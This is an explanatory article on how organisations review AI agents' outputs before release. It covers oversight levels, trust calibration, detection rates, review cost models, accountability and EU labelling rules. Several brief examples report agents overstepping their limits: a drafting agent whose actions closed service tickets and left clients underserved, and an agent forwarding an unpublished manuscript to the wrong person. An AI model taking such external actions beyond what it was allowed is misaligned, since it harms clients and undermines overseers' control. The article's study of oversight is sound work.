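# Human review of AI agent outputs before public or external action: oversight levels and trust calibration

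## Levels of human oversight and what trust calibration means

Human review of AI agent outputs means having a person check what an AI system has written, or proposes to do, before it takes effect outside the organisation that runs the system. Review has become more important because AI systems now not only answer questions but also send emails to customers, post on social media, submit forms and write reports that senior officials act on. Some organisations review every step before the agent takes it, some review only the finished text before it goes out, some check a small share of the work afterwards, and some do no review. The choice depends on what a person's time costs, how many errors that person would catch, and whether people's confidence in the agent matches what it can do.

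### Agents, drafts and releases

An agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, connected to software functions, called tools, that let it search the web, run code, edit a file or send a message. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and act within an environment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* contrasts generative AI, which may describe what someone should do, with agentic AI, which can attempt to do it.

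*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) separates an agent's model from the "harness" (the surrounding software that supplies tools, memory and permissions), the environment in which its actions land, and the person or institution that delegates authority. The separation matters for oversight because a model's capability does not determine what it can publish. Even a weak model may have the password to the organisation's main account.

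Reviewing a text differs from approving an action. A reviewer can read the whole text and compare it with the facts, but an approver usually sees an instruction, such as "send to list 4", and has to find out who is on the list to understand its effect. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a human checkpoint as a point where execution pauses until a person gives permission, clarification or other input. It counts intermediate steps (tool calls, data access, handovers to other agents), as well as the final output, as behaviour that needs governing. An editor who reads only the finished text sees none of those steps. If the agent emailed a hospital to confirm a casualty figure while drafting, it took an external action before the editor opened the document.

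Release is the decisive moment because the organisation then loses control of the output. Anyone with access can easily correct a draft, but a sent email stays in other people's inboxes, and deleting a post doesn't remove screenshots of it. When an action can't be fully undone, the Government of Canada recommends previews and human approvals beforehand, and withdrawing or adjusting the output or notifying people afterwards. The steps taken afterwards are only repairs, because people have already read the message.

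It can be hard to tell where drafting ends and release begins. The Canadian guide describes a failure pattern in which an agent was supposed only to draft replies to service requests. The ticketing system automatically marked cases as resolved after certain reply and routing actions, so the agent's drafting during a busy period closed cases and left some clients with incomplete service. An organisation that wants a person to review every external action beforehand therefore has to know which of its systems turn an internal step into an external one.

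### Six levels of oversight

Suppose the press office of a city water utility uses an agent that can read the incident log, write notices, post to social media and email a list of journalists. When a main bursts, the agent can work under any of six arrangements, ordered here roughly from the most human involvement to the least.

**Per-action approval.** A press officer must allow or refuse each step before the agent takes it, including opening the incident log, looking up the affected streets, saving the draft, uploading it and emailing the journalists. A single notice may need a dozen approvals, most for steps that could do no harm.

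**Approval of a plan.** The agent submits a plan to read the log, draft a notice and two posts, and email the press list at four o'clock. The officer strikes out the email because the director wants to telephone two reporters first, and the agent carries out the rest. The officer makes one decision instead of the twelve that per-action approval required, but makes it before the notice is written, and so cannot catch a wrong street name in it.

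**Pre-release review.** The agent prepares the finished notice on its own, then stops. The officer checks the streets in it against the engineers' list, corrects one, and publishes the notice.

Under **sampled review**, an agent might answer reporters' routine questions about repair times directly, and on Friday an officer would read one reply in twenty, picked at random. A single bad reply then has a 95% chance of going unreviewed. If the same mistake recurs in forty replies, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Sampling can therefore reveal mistakes the agent repeats, but it does little to prevent a single serious error.

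**Live monitoring with power to stop.** During a night of storms, the agent posts an update every few minutes while a duty officer watches the feed and can halt all posting with a button. The first wrong update becomes public before the officer can react, but the officer can then stop the agent from posting another.

**No review.** The agent keeps the service-status page current and nobody looks at it unless a resident complains.

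The order of the fourth and fifth levels is debatable. Live monitoring can cut an incident short, which a Friday sample cannot do. But sampling guarantees that someone reads some outputs carefully, whereas a person monitoring overnight may watch them scroll past without reading them closely. An office can also mix levels, for example by sampling outputs about repair times and reviewing anything about drinking-water safety before release.

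### The ten-step scale and the five user roles

Engineers were ranking such arrangements long before language models. The usual starting point is Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching their limits of depth and fully autonomous robots did not exist, so the practical question was how much of the work a person at the surface could hand to a computer. Their scale has ten steps. In the wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave it in 2000, the computer:

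1. offers no help;
2. offers a complete set of alternatives;
3. narrows them to a few;
4. suggests one;
5. carries out that suggestion if the person approves;
6. gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts;
7. acts, then necessarily informs the person;
8. informs the person only if asked;
9. informs the person only if it decides to;
10. decides everything and ignores the person.

Feng and colleagues base their scale for AI agents on the user's role. They describe how five designs of the same agent would handle one request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An *operator* does the planning and asks the agent for help, such as a summary of a paper. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent, can edit both freely, and can take over at any time. A *consultant* gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads, and can ask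 for changes but cannot take over. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it meets an obstacle, such as a login screen, or needs approval for a consequential step. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

| Level of oversight | Nearest step in Sheridan and Verplank | Nearest role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 5, for every step | Operator |
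| Approval of a plan | 5, once, for the plan | Collaborator or consultant |
| Pre-release review | 5, for the release only | Approver |
| Sampled review | 7 or 8 | No exact match; closest to observer |
| Live monitoring with power to stop | 6 if a delay leaves time to veto, otherwise 7 | Observer |
| No review | 9 or 10 | Observer who is not looking |

The six levels fit the two scales only loosely. Three of them fall on step 5 of the older scale, because that scale describes who decides about one action, while these three levels differ in how much work each decision covers. Sampled review does not fit properly on either scale, because it only makes sense for a stream of outputs and both scales follow a single task from start to finish.

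The role names can also mislead. An approver sees only the obstacles and the few consequential steps, so a person who approves every step is closer to an operator. Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for the human, but another well-known scale, from Morris and colleagues (2023) and included in the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026), uses it for the AI. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI system, so an agent's "approver" may not be human, which is worth checking when a vendor cites the framework. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts Feng and colleagues' five roles and attaches stricter controls to the higher levels of autonomy.

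Feng and colleagues' more useful contribution may be the claim that autonomy is a design decision. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They distinguish it from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which grows with the tools available to the agent. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. An organisation therefore moves down the list of levels because somebody decides to, not simply because the model has improved.

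Zhu and Cai object to ranking autonomy on a single ladder. They argue that a ladder hides the variables that most determine usefulness and risk, and they propose three separate dimensions: what changes the system may initiate and on whose authority, how long its goals and credentials persist, and how directly its actions affect live services and people. The objection has merit. Sampled review carries little risk when an agent tidies an archive but is reckless when an agent issues boil-water notices. The level of oversight describes only what the human does, so it should be stated together with what the agent may do.

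### Two purposes of review

Organisations involve a person before releasing an AI agent's output for two reasons, which they often conflate. They want to catch errors and to make a named person answerable for what goes out. *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation*, an Aalto University course text, summarises the distinction as "review checks quality, while approval preserves authority."

Review can serve one purpose without serving the other. An intern who carefully reads every notice but signs none can catch errors without being answerable for the notices, while a director who signs forty a day unread is answerable for all of them but catches no errors. Evidence that an agent rarely errs, or that reviewers seldom notice when it does, therefore weakens only the case for review as a way to catch errors. A utility might have excellent evidence that its agent writes accurate notices and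 still want a person to sign the one telling residents that the water is safe.

Someone can be answerable for an agent's outputs even if nobody reads every one, though. The Government of Canada makes a designated human owner answerable for the agent's whole operation, even when the agent acts autonomously within its permissions. This is reasonable if the owner can pause the agent and sees enough of its work to know when to do so. Otherwise, the public can hold someone responsible but has little protection. Laws, government guidance and newsroom codes define human review in their own ways, and not all for the same purpose.

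### Trust calibration

How much a person checks an agent's work depends partly on how much they trust the agent. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, the standard account, opens with failures caused by too much trust and too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

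Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Calibration is how closely that trust matches the automation's real capabilities. They call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it distrust, which may lead to disuse. In review, the two failures are over-reliance and under-reliance. A press officer who publishes the agent's outage figures unread, because the last fifty were right, is over-relying if the agent is unreliable on figures. One who rewrites every road-closure notice from scratch, though the agent gets them right, is under-relying and has less time to check the figures.

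Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, because workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect reliance. An editor with four minutes to deadline may publish a draft she does not trust. Reliance is easier for people studying review to observe, because they can see what reviewers check and what they let through. In practice, trust calibration therefore means how closely a person's reliance on the agent matches the agent's reliability on the task at hand.

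The words "on the task at hand" matter because an agent can be more reliable at one task than another. Lee and See add two further properties of well-placed trust. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. *Specificity* is whether that trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time or to the system as a whole. Suppose an agent gets 99% of road-closure notices and 80% of quotations from officials right, and writes equal numbers of each. An officer who treats everything it writes as about 90% reliable is almost perfectly calibrated on average, but she is wrong about both kinds of text, so she checks the closures too much and the quotations too little. A change of model could make even her average estimate wrong, and she may see no difference on her screen.

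Hiring sceptics as reviewers may not be much of a safeguard, because suspicious people do not necessarily have well-calibrated trust. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures under one condition, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. They call the result unexpected and cautiously suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine's performance.

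Lee and See name three bases for trust in automation: performance (what it does, including its record), process (how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust that rests on only one of them tends to be fragile. With language-model agents, the process is hard for a press officer to inspect and the purpose is usually as broad as "help with communications", so trust rests mostly on the agent's record. Lee and See also observe that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. Every move from per-action approval towards no review replaces some supervision with trust, and if the agent's past work is poorly documented, there is little evidence for judging whether that trust is warranted.

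### Automation bias, approval fatigue and detection rate

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, or in spite of it. For example, a press officer publishes an agent's notice that says "Mill Road" even though the engineers' list, open in the next window, says "Mill Street". *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* applies the term to users who defer to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. A related problem is complacency, a lapse in monitoring. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. A press officer who reviews drafts between telephone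 calls works under these conditions.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with approving many requests, most of them harmless. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asked users for approval before it ran commands or modified files, and over time they stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. (Anthropic has since changed the default on several subscription plans, as it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.) Approval fatigue becomes more likely as an office asks a person to approve more steps. At the water utility, the officer who has clicked "allow" on eleven lookups and saves is likely to click it on the twelfth request, which emails the press list.

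The detection rate is the share of seriously wrong outputs that a reviewer catches, and the miss rate is the share the reviewer misses. If a manager plants twenty notices with known mistakes among a month's real ones and the reviewer stops fourteen, her detection rate is 70% and her miss rate is 30%. These planted mistakes, called seeded errors, are necessary because the number of errors a reviewer finds in ordinary work doesn't show how many she missed. The approval rate doesn't show this either, since a reviewer who approves 98 requests out of 100 may have stopped the only two bad ones or approved ten other bad ones. A high detection rate is not enough on its own, because a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100%. The value of a given rate depends on how often the agent errs, how much harm an error does once it is public, and how much the reviewer's time costs.

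## When review is worth its cost

Review pays for itself when the losses it prevents exceed what it costs. Four quantities decide this for any one kind of output. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are seriously wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong one goes out, *d* the reviewer's detection rate, and *c* the cost of one review, counting the delay as well as the reviewer's time. An output released unread carries an expected loss of *p* × *L*. A reviewer removes the fraction *d* of that loss, so review pays when

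*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

A simpler rule, without *d*, is to send an answer for review when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining probability estimates, traces this rule to Murphy (1977). The rule assumes that review catches every fault. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) drops that assumption and gives each reviewed item a residual chance of error, *r*. Review then pays when *p* − *r* exceeds *c*/*L*. If reviewers only remove errors, *r* equals *p* × (1 − *d*), and this condition is the same as the rule with *d*. But reviewers also introduce errors, as when a press officer changes a street name that was right. If they introduce more errors than they remove, *r* exceeds *p* and review does harm even when it costs nothing.

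Reviewers also stop good outputs. If *f* is the share of good outputs that a reviewer wrongly holds back, and *g* is the cost of each, the condition becomes

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *g*

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article on people placed inside automated decisions, that anyone who tries to catch more true cases will usually raise more false alarms too. A manager who tells reviewers to be stricter should therefore expect both *d* and *f* to rise. This hardly matters for most press notices, because a false alarm delays the notice by an hour. It does matter for a boil-water notice, because people keep drinking the water while a reviewer holds the notice.

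### A worked example

The figures below are invented. A press office uses an agent to answer questions from the public and, later, to brief a minister. Each review costs £20.

| Output | *p* | *L* | *d* | Expected benefit of one review | Does a £20 review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reply | 2% | £5,000 | 60% | £60 | Yes |
| Public reply, more accurate agent | 0.2% | £5,000 | 60% | £6 | No |
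| Minister's briefing, more accurate agent | 0.2% | £100,000 | 60% | £120 | Yes |
| Public reply, weaker reviewer | 2% | £5,000 | 13.6% | £13.60 | No |

For public replies and a 60% detection rate, the break-even value of *p* is about 0.67%. If the agent makes a serious error in fewer than one reply in 150, the office loses money by reading them all. In the first case, the break-even detection rate is 20%. The last row's rate of 13.6% is below that, and it is plausible because one experiment on reviewers found the same rate.

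False alarms change little if they are cheap. If reviewers wrongly hold back 5% of good replies at £30 each, this adds £1.47 to the cost of a review. At 10% and £400 each, it adds £39.20, which is nearly all of the £40 surplus in the first row.

Because *p*, *d* and *L* multiply, a tenfold improvement in the agent lowers the value of review as much as a tenfold fall in the stakes. A vendor's claim that its agent is 99.8% accurate is therefore not enough to decide whether review is worthwhile, which also depends on what the agent is writing and who is checking it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food assistance, gives some support for treating the reviewer's performance as equal in importance to the AI's. In the simulation, AI flags likely payment errors and a caseworker tries to correct them, which uses up review time even when the correction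 fails. Raising the chance that the AI flags a detectable error from 60% to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions that met the error target from 17 to 21. Raising caseworkers' success at correcting flagged errors by the same amount produced the same increase.

Even when review saves more than it costs, the result can still be bad. In the minister's case, the reviewer misses 40% of the errors, so the expected loss is still £80 per briefing. The formula only compares reviewing with not reviewing. An office may conclude that neither is good enough and have a person write the briefing instead.

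### Reversibility and the size of the loss

The loss *L* is what remains after the organisation has done all it can to correct the error. Suppose the agent posts the same public reply on a web page that staff can edit. If someone notices nine errors in ten within the hour, at a cost of £200 each, and the tenth costs the full £5,000, the average loss is £680. The benefit of a review is then £8.16, which is less than the review costs. An error in the same text emailed to 40,000 customers would still cost £5,000, because nobody can recall the email.

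In *Ironies of Automation*, an essay on chemical plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and inexpensive. An aircraft in the air cannot stop, so someone or something has to stabilise it. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever the expense. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued that they should not build the plant. Zhu and Cai apply the same reasoning to AI agents, arguing that an organisation needs stronger evidence and controls to have the same confidence when effects are hard to reverse.

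An error is only reversible in practice if somebody notices it. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, a blog post about student services, suggests asking how easy a mistake would be to spot as well as how easy it would be to correct. A poor chatbot reply is often obvious to the person who receives it, while a flawed decision inside an internal workflow can be much harder to see. This is a reason not to treat internal documents as low-risk by default. If a water utility names the wrong street, thousands of residents can point out the mistake, but a wrong figure in a minister's briefing reaches perhaps three readers, none of whom may know the right one.

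Errors cause further losses when they lead to later errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose unreviewed actions build on earlier unreviewed actions. If actions did not build on each other, the lowest-cost policy in the model would be to review every action when the expected harm from one exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. Because they do, reviewing some actions is worthwhile even when the expected harm from a single action is less than the cost of a review. In the model's illustration, the lowest-cost policy is to review about a fifth of actions when the harm is a third of the review cost, and 92% when it is four-fifths. These figures come from assumed parameters, and the model assumes that review catches every error.

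### What a review really costs

The £20 in the example doesn't show how an agent with a reviewer compares with a person who does the work alone. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, the answer depends on how long checking takes relative to producing the work. When an agent copies fields out of a document, checking is so much quicker than copying that the tool saves money even if a person reviews everything. In judgement-heavy work, checking takes nearly as long as deciding, so the saving disappears. A press officer can confirm a street name in seconds, but she has to read most of what the agent read to find out whether a briefing has left out the most important fact.

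Errors that reviewers miss also take time to repair later. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team as a queue and add expected repair time to review time. In one of their illustrations, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, it takes half an hour to review, but 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes review and later needs a long repair, so the average time per task is 0.85 hours. The team saves 15% of its time per task, but tasks wait longer than before unless the team was already working at more than about 76% of capacity, because an occasional long repair delays the tasks behind it.

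Reviewing a draft takes paid time and, on a busy day, delays the other drafts. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer who minimises total losses reads a draft only if its apparent risk exceeds θ/(κ*K*), where θ is the loss from delaying the queue, κ is her skill at finding errors and *K* is the loss from an error that escapes. In their numerical example, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the threshold rises from about 11% to about 33%. The reviewer would therefore check a draft with a 25% chance of error in a quiet week but not in a busy one, even though the model assumes no laziness or bias. Bartolucci and Vivo did not test the model on real reviewers.

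### Why the detection rate is not fixed

An office has to measure *d* by testing before using the formula, which assumes the value is known. That value changes with the reviewer's effort, the agent's accuracy, the volume of work and the kind of error.

Review effort has diminishing returns. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI reviewers checking AI drafts seeded with errors. A reviewer that made one lookup caught 32% of the errors, three lookups caught 48%, and nine, enough to check every line, caught them all. The experiment counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong. If 2% are wrong, a full check takes 27 minutes to prevent an expected loss of 12 minutes, while a single lookup takes three minutes to prevent an expected loss of 3.84. These catch rates are for language models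 and should not be applied to human reviewers such as press officers. Still, the choice is often wider than full review or none, because a quick look at the riskiest line may be worthwhile even when a thorough read is not.

Reviewers can become less effective as an agent improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on AI output in high-stakes fields, cites evidence that human inspectors miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if an employer pays reviewers only for the accuracy of the final output, the pay needed to keep them checking grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. This is because a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right nearly every time, and so earns almost as much as one who reads carefully. In the worked example, reducing the agent's error rate from 2% to 0.2% cuts the value of a review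 from £60 to £6, or to £3 if the reviewer's detection rate halves as a result.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge explained why this happens to conscientious people. Designers automate a process because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the machine's work, which she called "an impossible task". If the machine weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot follow its decisions in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

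Reviewers' attention also lapses. Bainbridge, citing vigilance studies dating back to Mackworth in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Requiring reviewers to tick a box that reads "I have checked the facts" probably works no better.

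Operators who only monitor also lose skill through lack of practice, yet they need more skill than usual when the system fails. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators so seldom have to step in. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this by assuming that people learn mainly from the AI's failures and forget in between. The better the AI, the larger the share of work people must do themselves to stay competent. In the model, radiologists would have to do more than nine in ten cases themselves, which would cancel most of the reason for buying the AI. The result weakens if checking a correct output also teaches something, and it disappears only if checking teaches as much as diagnosing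 a failure does.

Some of this does not apply to office work. Bainbridge's operators monitored a process that kept running, whereas a finished notice is not released until someone approves it. Her half-hour limit therefore applies more directly to live monitoring than to pre-release review. An officer who could never write as fast as the agent can also still compare a street name with the engineers' list. The argument applies most strongly where the reviewer has no independent source and must judge by plausibility, as with a summary of 300 pages that she has not read. It also becomes stronger each year that junior staff review notices without ever having written one.

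### Limited hours and shared errors

An agent can double its output much faster than a press office can double its staff. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a paper on labour demand, gives an example in which software can check 20% of the work automatically and the staff have time to check half of the rest, so 60% gets checked. If the volume doubles but the staff does not grow, the share falls to 40%. *Flow-by-Flow* adds a case in which the AI improves but the public is worse off. A review agency receives three times as many applications, and although better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

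Offices tend to respond by approving every output with less scrutiny rather than openly leaving 60% unread. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes this in software teams, where an engineer must sign off each change that a coding agent proposes. Once changes arrive faster than anyone can understand them, engineers approve them because the automated tests passed, and the record doesn't show whether they read the code. The paper argues that adding more automated tests makes this worse, because test results are quicker to read than code. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a good test catches errors that a tired engineer would miss, and the paper offers schematic examples rather than measurements. Its point that a test covers only what someone thought to specify is more convincing. People who handle security reports and mathematical papers already face similar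 queues.

A reviewer is also of little use against an error that she shares with the agent. If the engineers' list has the wrong street, the agent copies it, and the officer who checks the notice against the same list finds no error. In such cases, checking a second source would do more good than adding a second reviewer. Suppose that half of all serious errors come from shared sources and that the reviewer catches none of those but 60% of the others. She then catches 30% of serious errors overall. A second reviewer who works independently raises that only to 42%, rather than the 84% expected if each reviewer had an independent 60% chance of catching any error.

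A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary will miss whatever it leaves out. According to the University of Kent's post, by the time a case reaches a member of staff, the system has already interpreted it, selected what seems relevant and offered one action as the default. The risk is greater when the reviewer is another AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that if the two AIs fail in the same ways, reliability can fall while the measured amount of verification stays the same.

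An organisation can partly control how much reviewers check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which people checked AI output more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. Reviewers will probably check a notice more if each street name links to its line in the incident log than if the notice comes with an instruction to be careful.

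### Green's critique of human oversight policies

A rule that requires human review may do harm as well as waste money if detection rates are often low and seldom measured. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues against such rules in government and surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven ask for human involvement that is "meaningful". Green found that almost none of them rest on evidence that people can do what the policy asks. The research he reviews suggests that people mostly cannot, because they defer to wrong advice, override right advice, and do not reliably improve with training or explanations.

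His second charge is that the policies make flawed systems acceptable. An agency that would hesitate to let an algorithm decide on its own goes ahead once a person has to approve the result. In the worked example, each public reply carries an expected loss of £100 without review, and a cautious director might refuse to launch the agent. If she assumes that reviewers catch 90% of errors, the expected cost falls to £30, including £20 for the review, and she launches. If they actually catch 13.6%, the expected cost is £106.40 per reply, more than it would be without review.

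The blame then falls on the wrong person. Green gives the example of the Detroit police, who arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, and the chief himself had said that it was wrong 96% of the time.

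Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which a reviewer can't check against a correct answer, whereas a public notice usually contains facts the reviewer can look up. Even for government algorithms, it would go too far to say that human review protects nobody. Crootof and colleagues describe Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, which accused people without any human involvement. An audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The audit was not a controlled experiment, and the cases that people reviewed may have been different from the others. But if even part of the gap is due to the reviewers, they spared many people a false accusation. The 44% error rate after human review still supports Green's other point, that no one should have been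 using the system.

Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works in tests, and then to obtain public approval. He does not want to remove the human. An office with an AI agent should apply the same burden of proof by requiring whoever cites human review as a safeguard to show what share of errors reviewers catch.

### Is it fair to hold the reviewer responsible?

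Defenders of review can argue that it makes somebody answerable for what goes out, even when it catches few errors. Crootof and colleagues list accountability as one of nine roles for a person in an automated process. Others include explaining a decision to the people it affects, treating them with dignity, and slowing the process down. For example, a resident who receives a wrong bill wants a person who can explain it and correct it.

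The reply is sound, but it doesn't show that the reviewer should be the one held responsible. Crootof and colleagues say a person may legitimately be responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without these, she may be what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for an outcome she could not affect. If she also shields the designers and managers who could have prevented it, she is a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that crushes to protect what is behind it.

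An officer approves 200 replies a day, spending about two minutes on each and working from a summary that leaves out the source. One reply is wrong and costs a customer £5,000. She could have stopped it, but she lacked the information and time to know that she should. Blaming her is unfair and doesn't deter mistakes, because trying harder would not have helped. Blame would be fair if she had the source open, 15 minutes to check the reply and a manager who welcomed rejections, but clicked "approve" without reading. The approval record is identical in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to give several reviewers the same seeded errors under the same conditions. If nearly all of them miss the errors, the fault lies in how the review is set up.

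People without real choices may not feel responsible either. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing an automated system, an AI limited participants to six, four, two or one possible interventions. Those with only one option felt less morally responsible when a crash followed. They did not hold the AI or its developer more responsible, so they assigned less responsibility overall. An organisation that adds a powerless approver to make someone accountable may therefore reduce accountability.

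A better candidate is the person who decided how the agent would work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour and forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. She did not see that email, and reviewing every email would have defeated the purpose of having the agent. The paper argues that she must still answer for the mistake because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, when she set the agent's rules and when she could have inspected its record and revised them. It distinguishes answering for a harm, which means giving reasons for those choices, from deserving blame, which requires something more. At the water utility, the director would be answerable for the wrong reply even if she never saw it, because she, and not the junior officer, chose the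 level of oversight and set the quota of 200.

Romanchuk and Bondar describe three options for an organisation whose reviewers cannot keep up. It can limit the agent's output to what people can check, make a named person responsible for a whole batch or system rather than each decision, or let the system act and accept liability as an organisation. They confine the argument to decisions that are irreversible or where mistakes have serious consequences. The utility could reasonably cap the agent's output of drinking-water notices so that an officer checks each one against the laboratory results, and make the director answerable for the routine replies as a whole.

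## What laws, government guidance and newsroom rules require before release

Whether a press office must check its agent's output before release depends on where the office is and what it publishes. In the European Union, it may publish a notice that nobody has read if it labels the notice as AI-generated. An Oregon state agency needs a person to take responsibility for the notice before releasing it. An Australian federal agency may let the agent publish while a person monitors it. Under British guidance, a manager should approve the agent once, before anyone switches it on. Only the European rule is a law, and the others are policies or guidance for public servants.

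### Oversight of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. Its oversight rule, Article 14, covers high-risk systems, which either serve one of the sensitive purposes listed in an annex or form part of a regulated product. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers (the companies that develop these systems) to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it with a button or similar control. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the law mentions by name.

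None of this requires anyone to read an output before it takes effect. Live monitoring with a stop button could satisfy Article 14 if it suited the system's risks. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

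Article 14 does not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules (law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A press office's drafting agent will probably fall outside both groups, although the same model would be high-risk in a system that screens job applicants.

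### The labelling rule and its exception for reviewed text

Article 50(4) affects many more press offices and has applied since 2 August 2026. An organisation that uses AI to write or alter text, and publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, must disclose that it used AI. The duty does not apply if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Review is therefore optional, but organisations that neither disclose nor review risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

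In its July guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) interprets "public interest" broadly enough to include a storm warning on a weather service's social media profile, a summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, and a listed company's report to investors. It interprets "published" more narrowly, to mean available to a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated readers. The water utility's notice about a burst main would fall under the rule, but an email to one customer or a minister's briefing would not. The rule therefore leaves out the internal documents in which errors are hardest to notice.

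The Commission requires reviewers to deliberately examine the substance of the text, know the subject, and at least check the facts. Editorial control means that someone with authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds exercises that authority. Spell-checking, automated review, the mere existence of an editorial policy, and "cursory editorial approval" don't count. In one example that does not meet the standard, a second AI reviews and edits articles, and a human editor then checks only the grammar.

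The exception also lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the review. Suppose a press officer approves a 300-word boil-water notice, and the agent then shortens it for social media. If the agent cuts the words "north of the river", people across the whole city will think they need to boil their water. Under the guidelines, the post needs a label or, presumably, another review. An organisation that relies on the exception should therefore review the text after the last edit by the agent or any tool that automatically reformats text for different channels.

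Whoever holds editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the public must be able to find their contact details easily. This can be a company or a public body, so the law doesn't require any individual to answer for the text. Police, however, may publish an AI-generated warning of a terrorist threat without a label or a review where the law authorises it for detecting or preventing crime. This is presumably because people can die if a warning is delayed, but a false warning could do more harm than almost anything else the rule covers.

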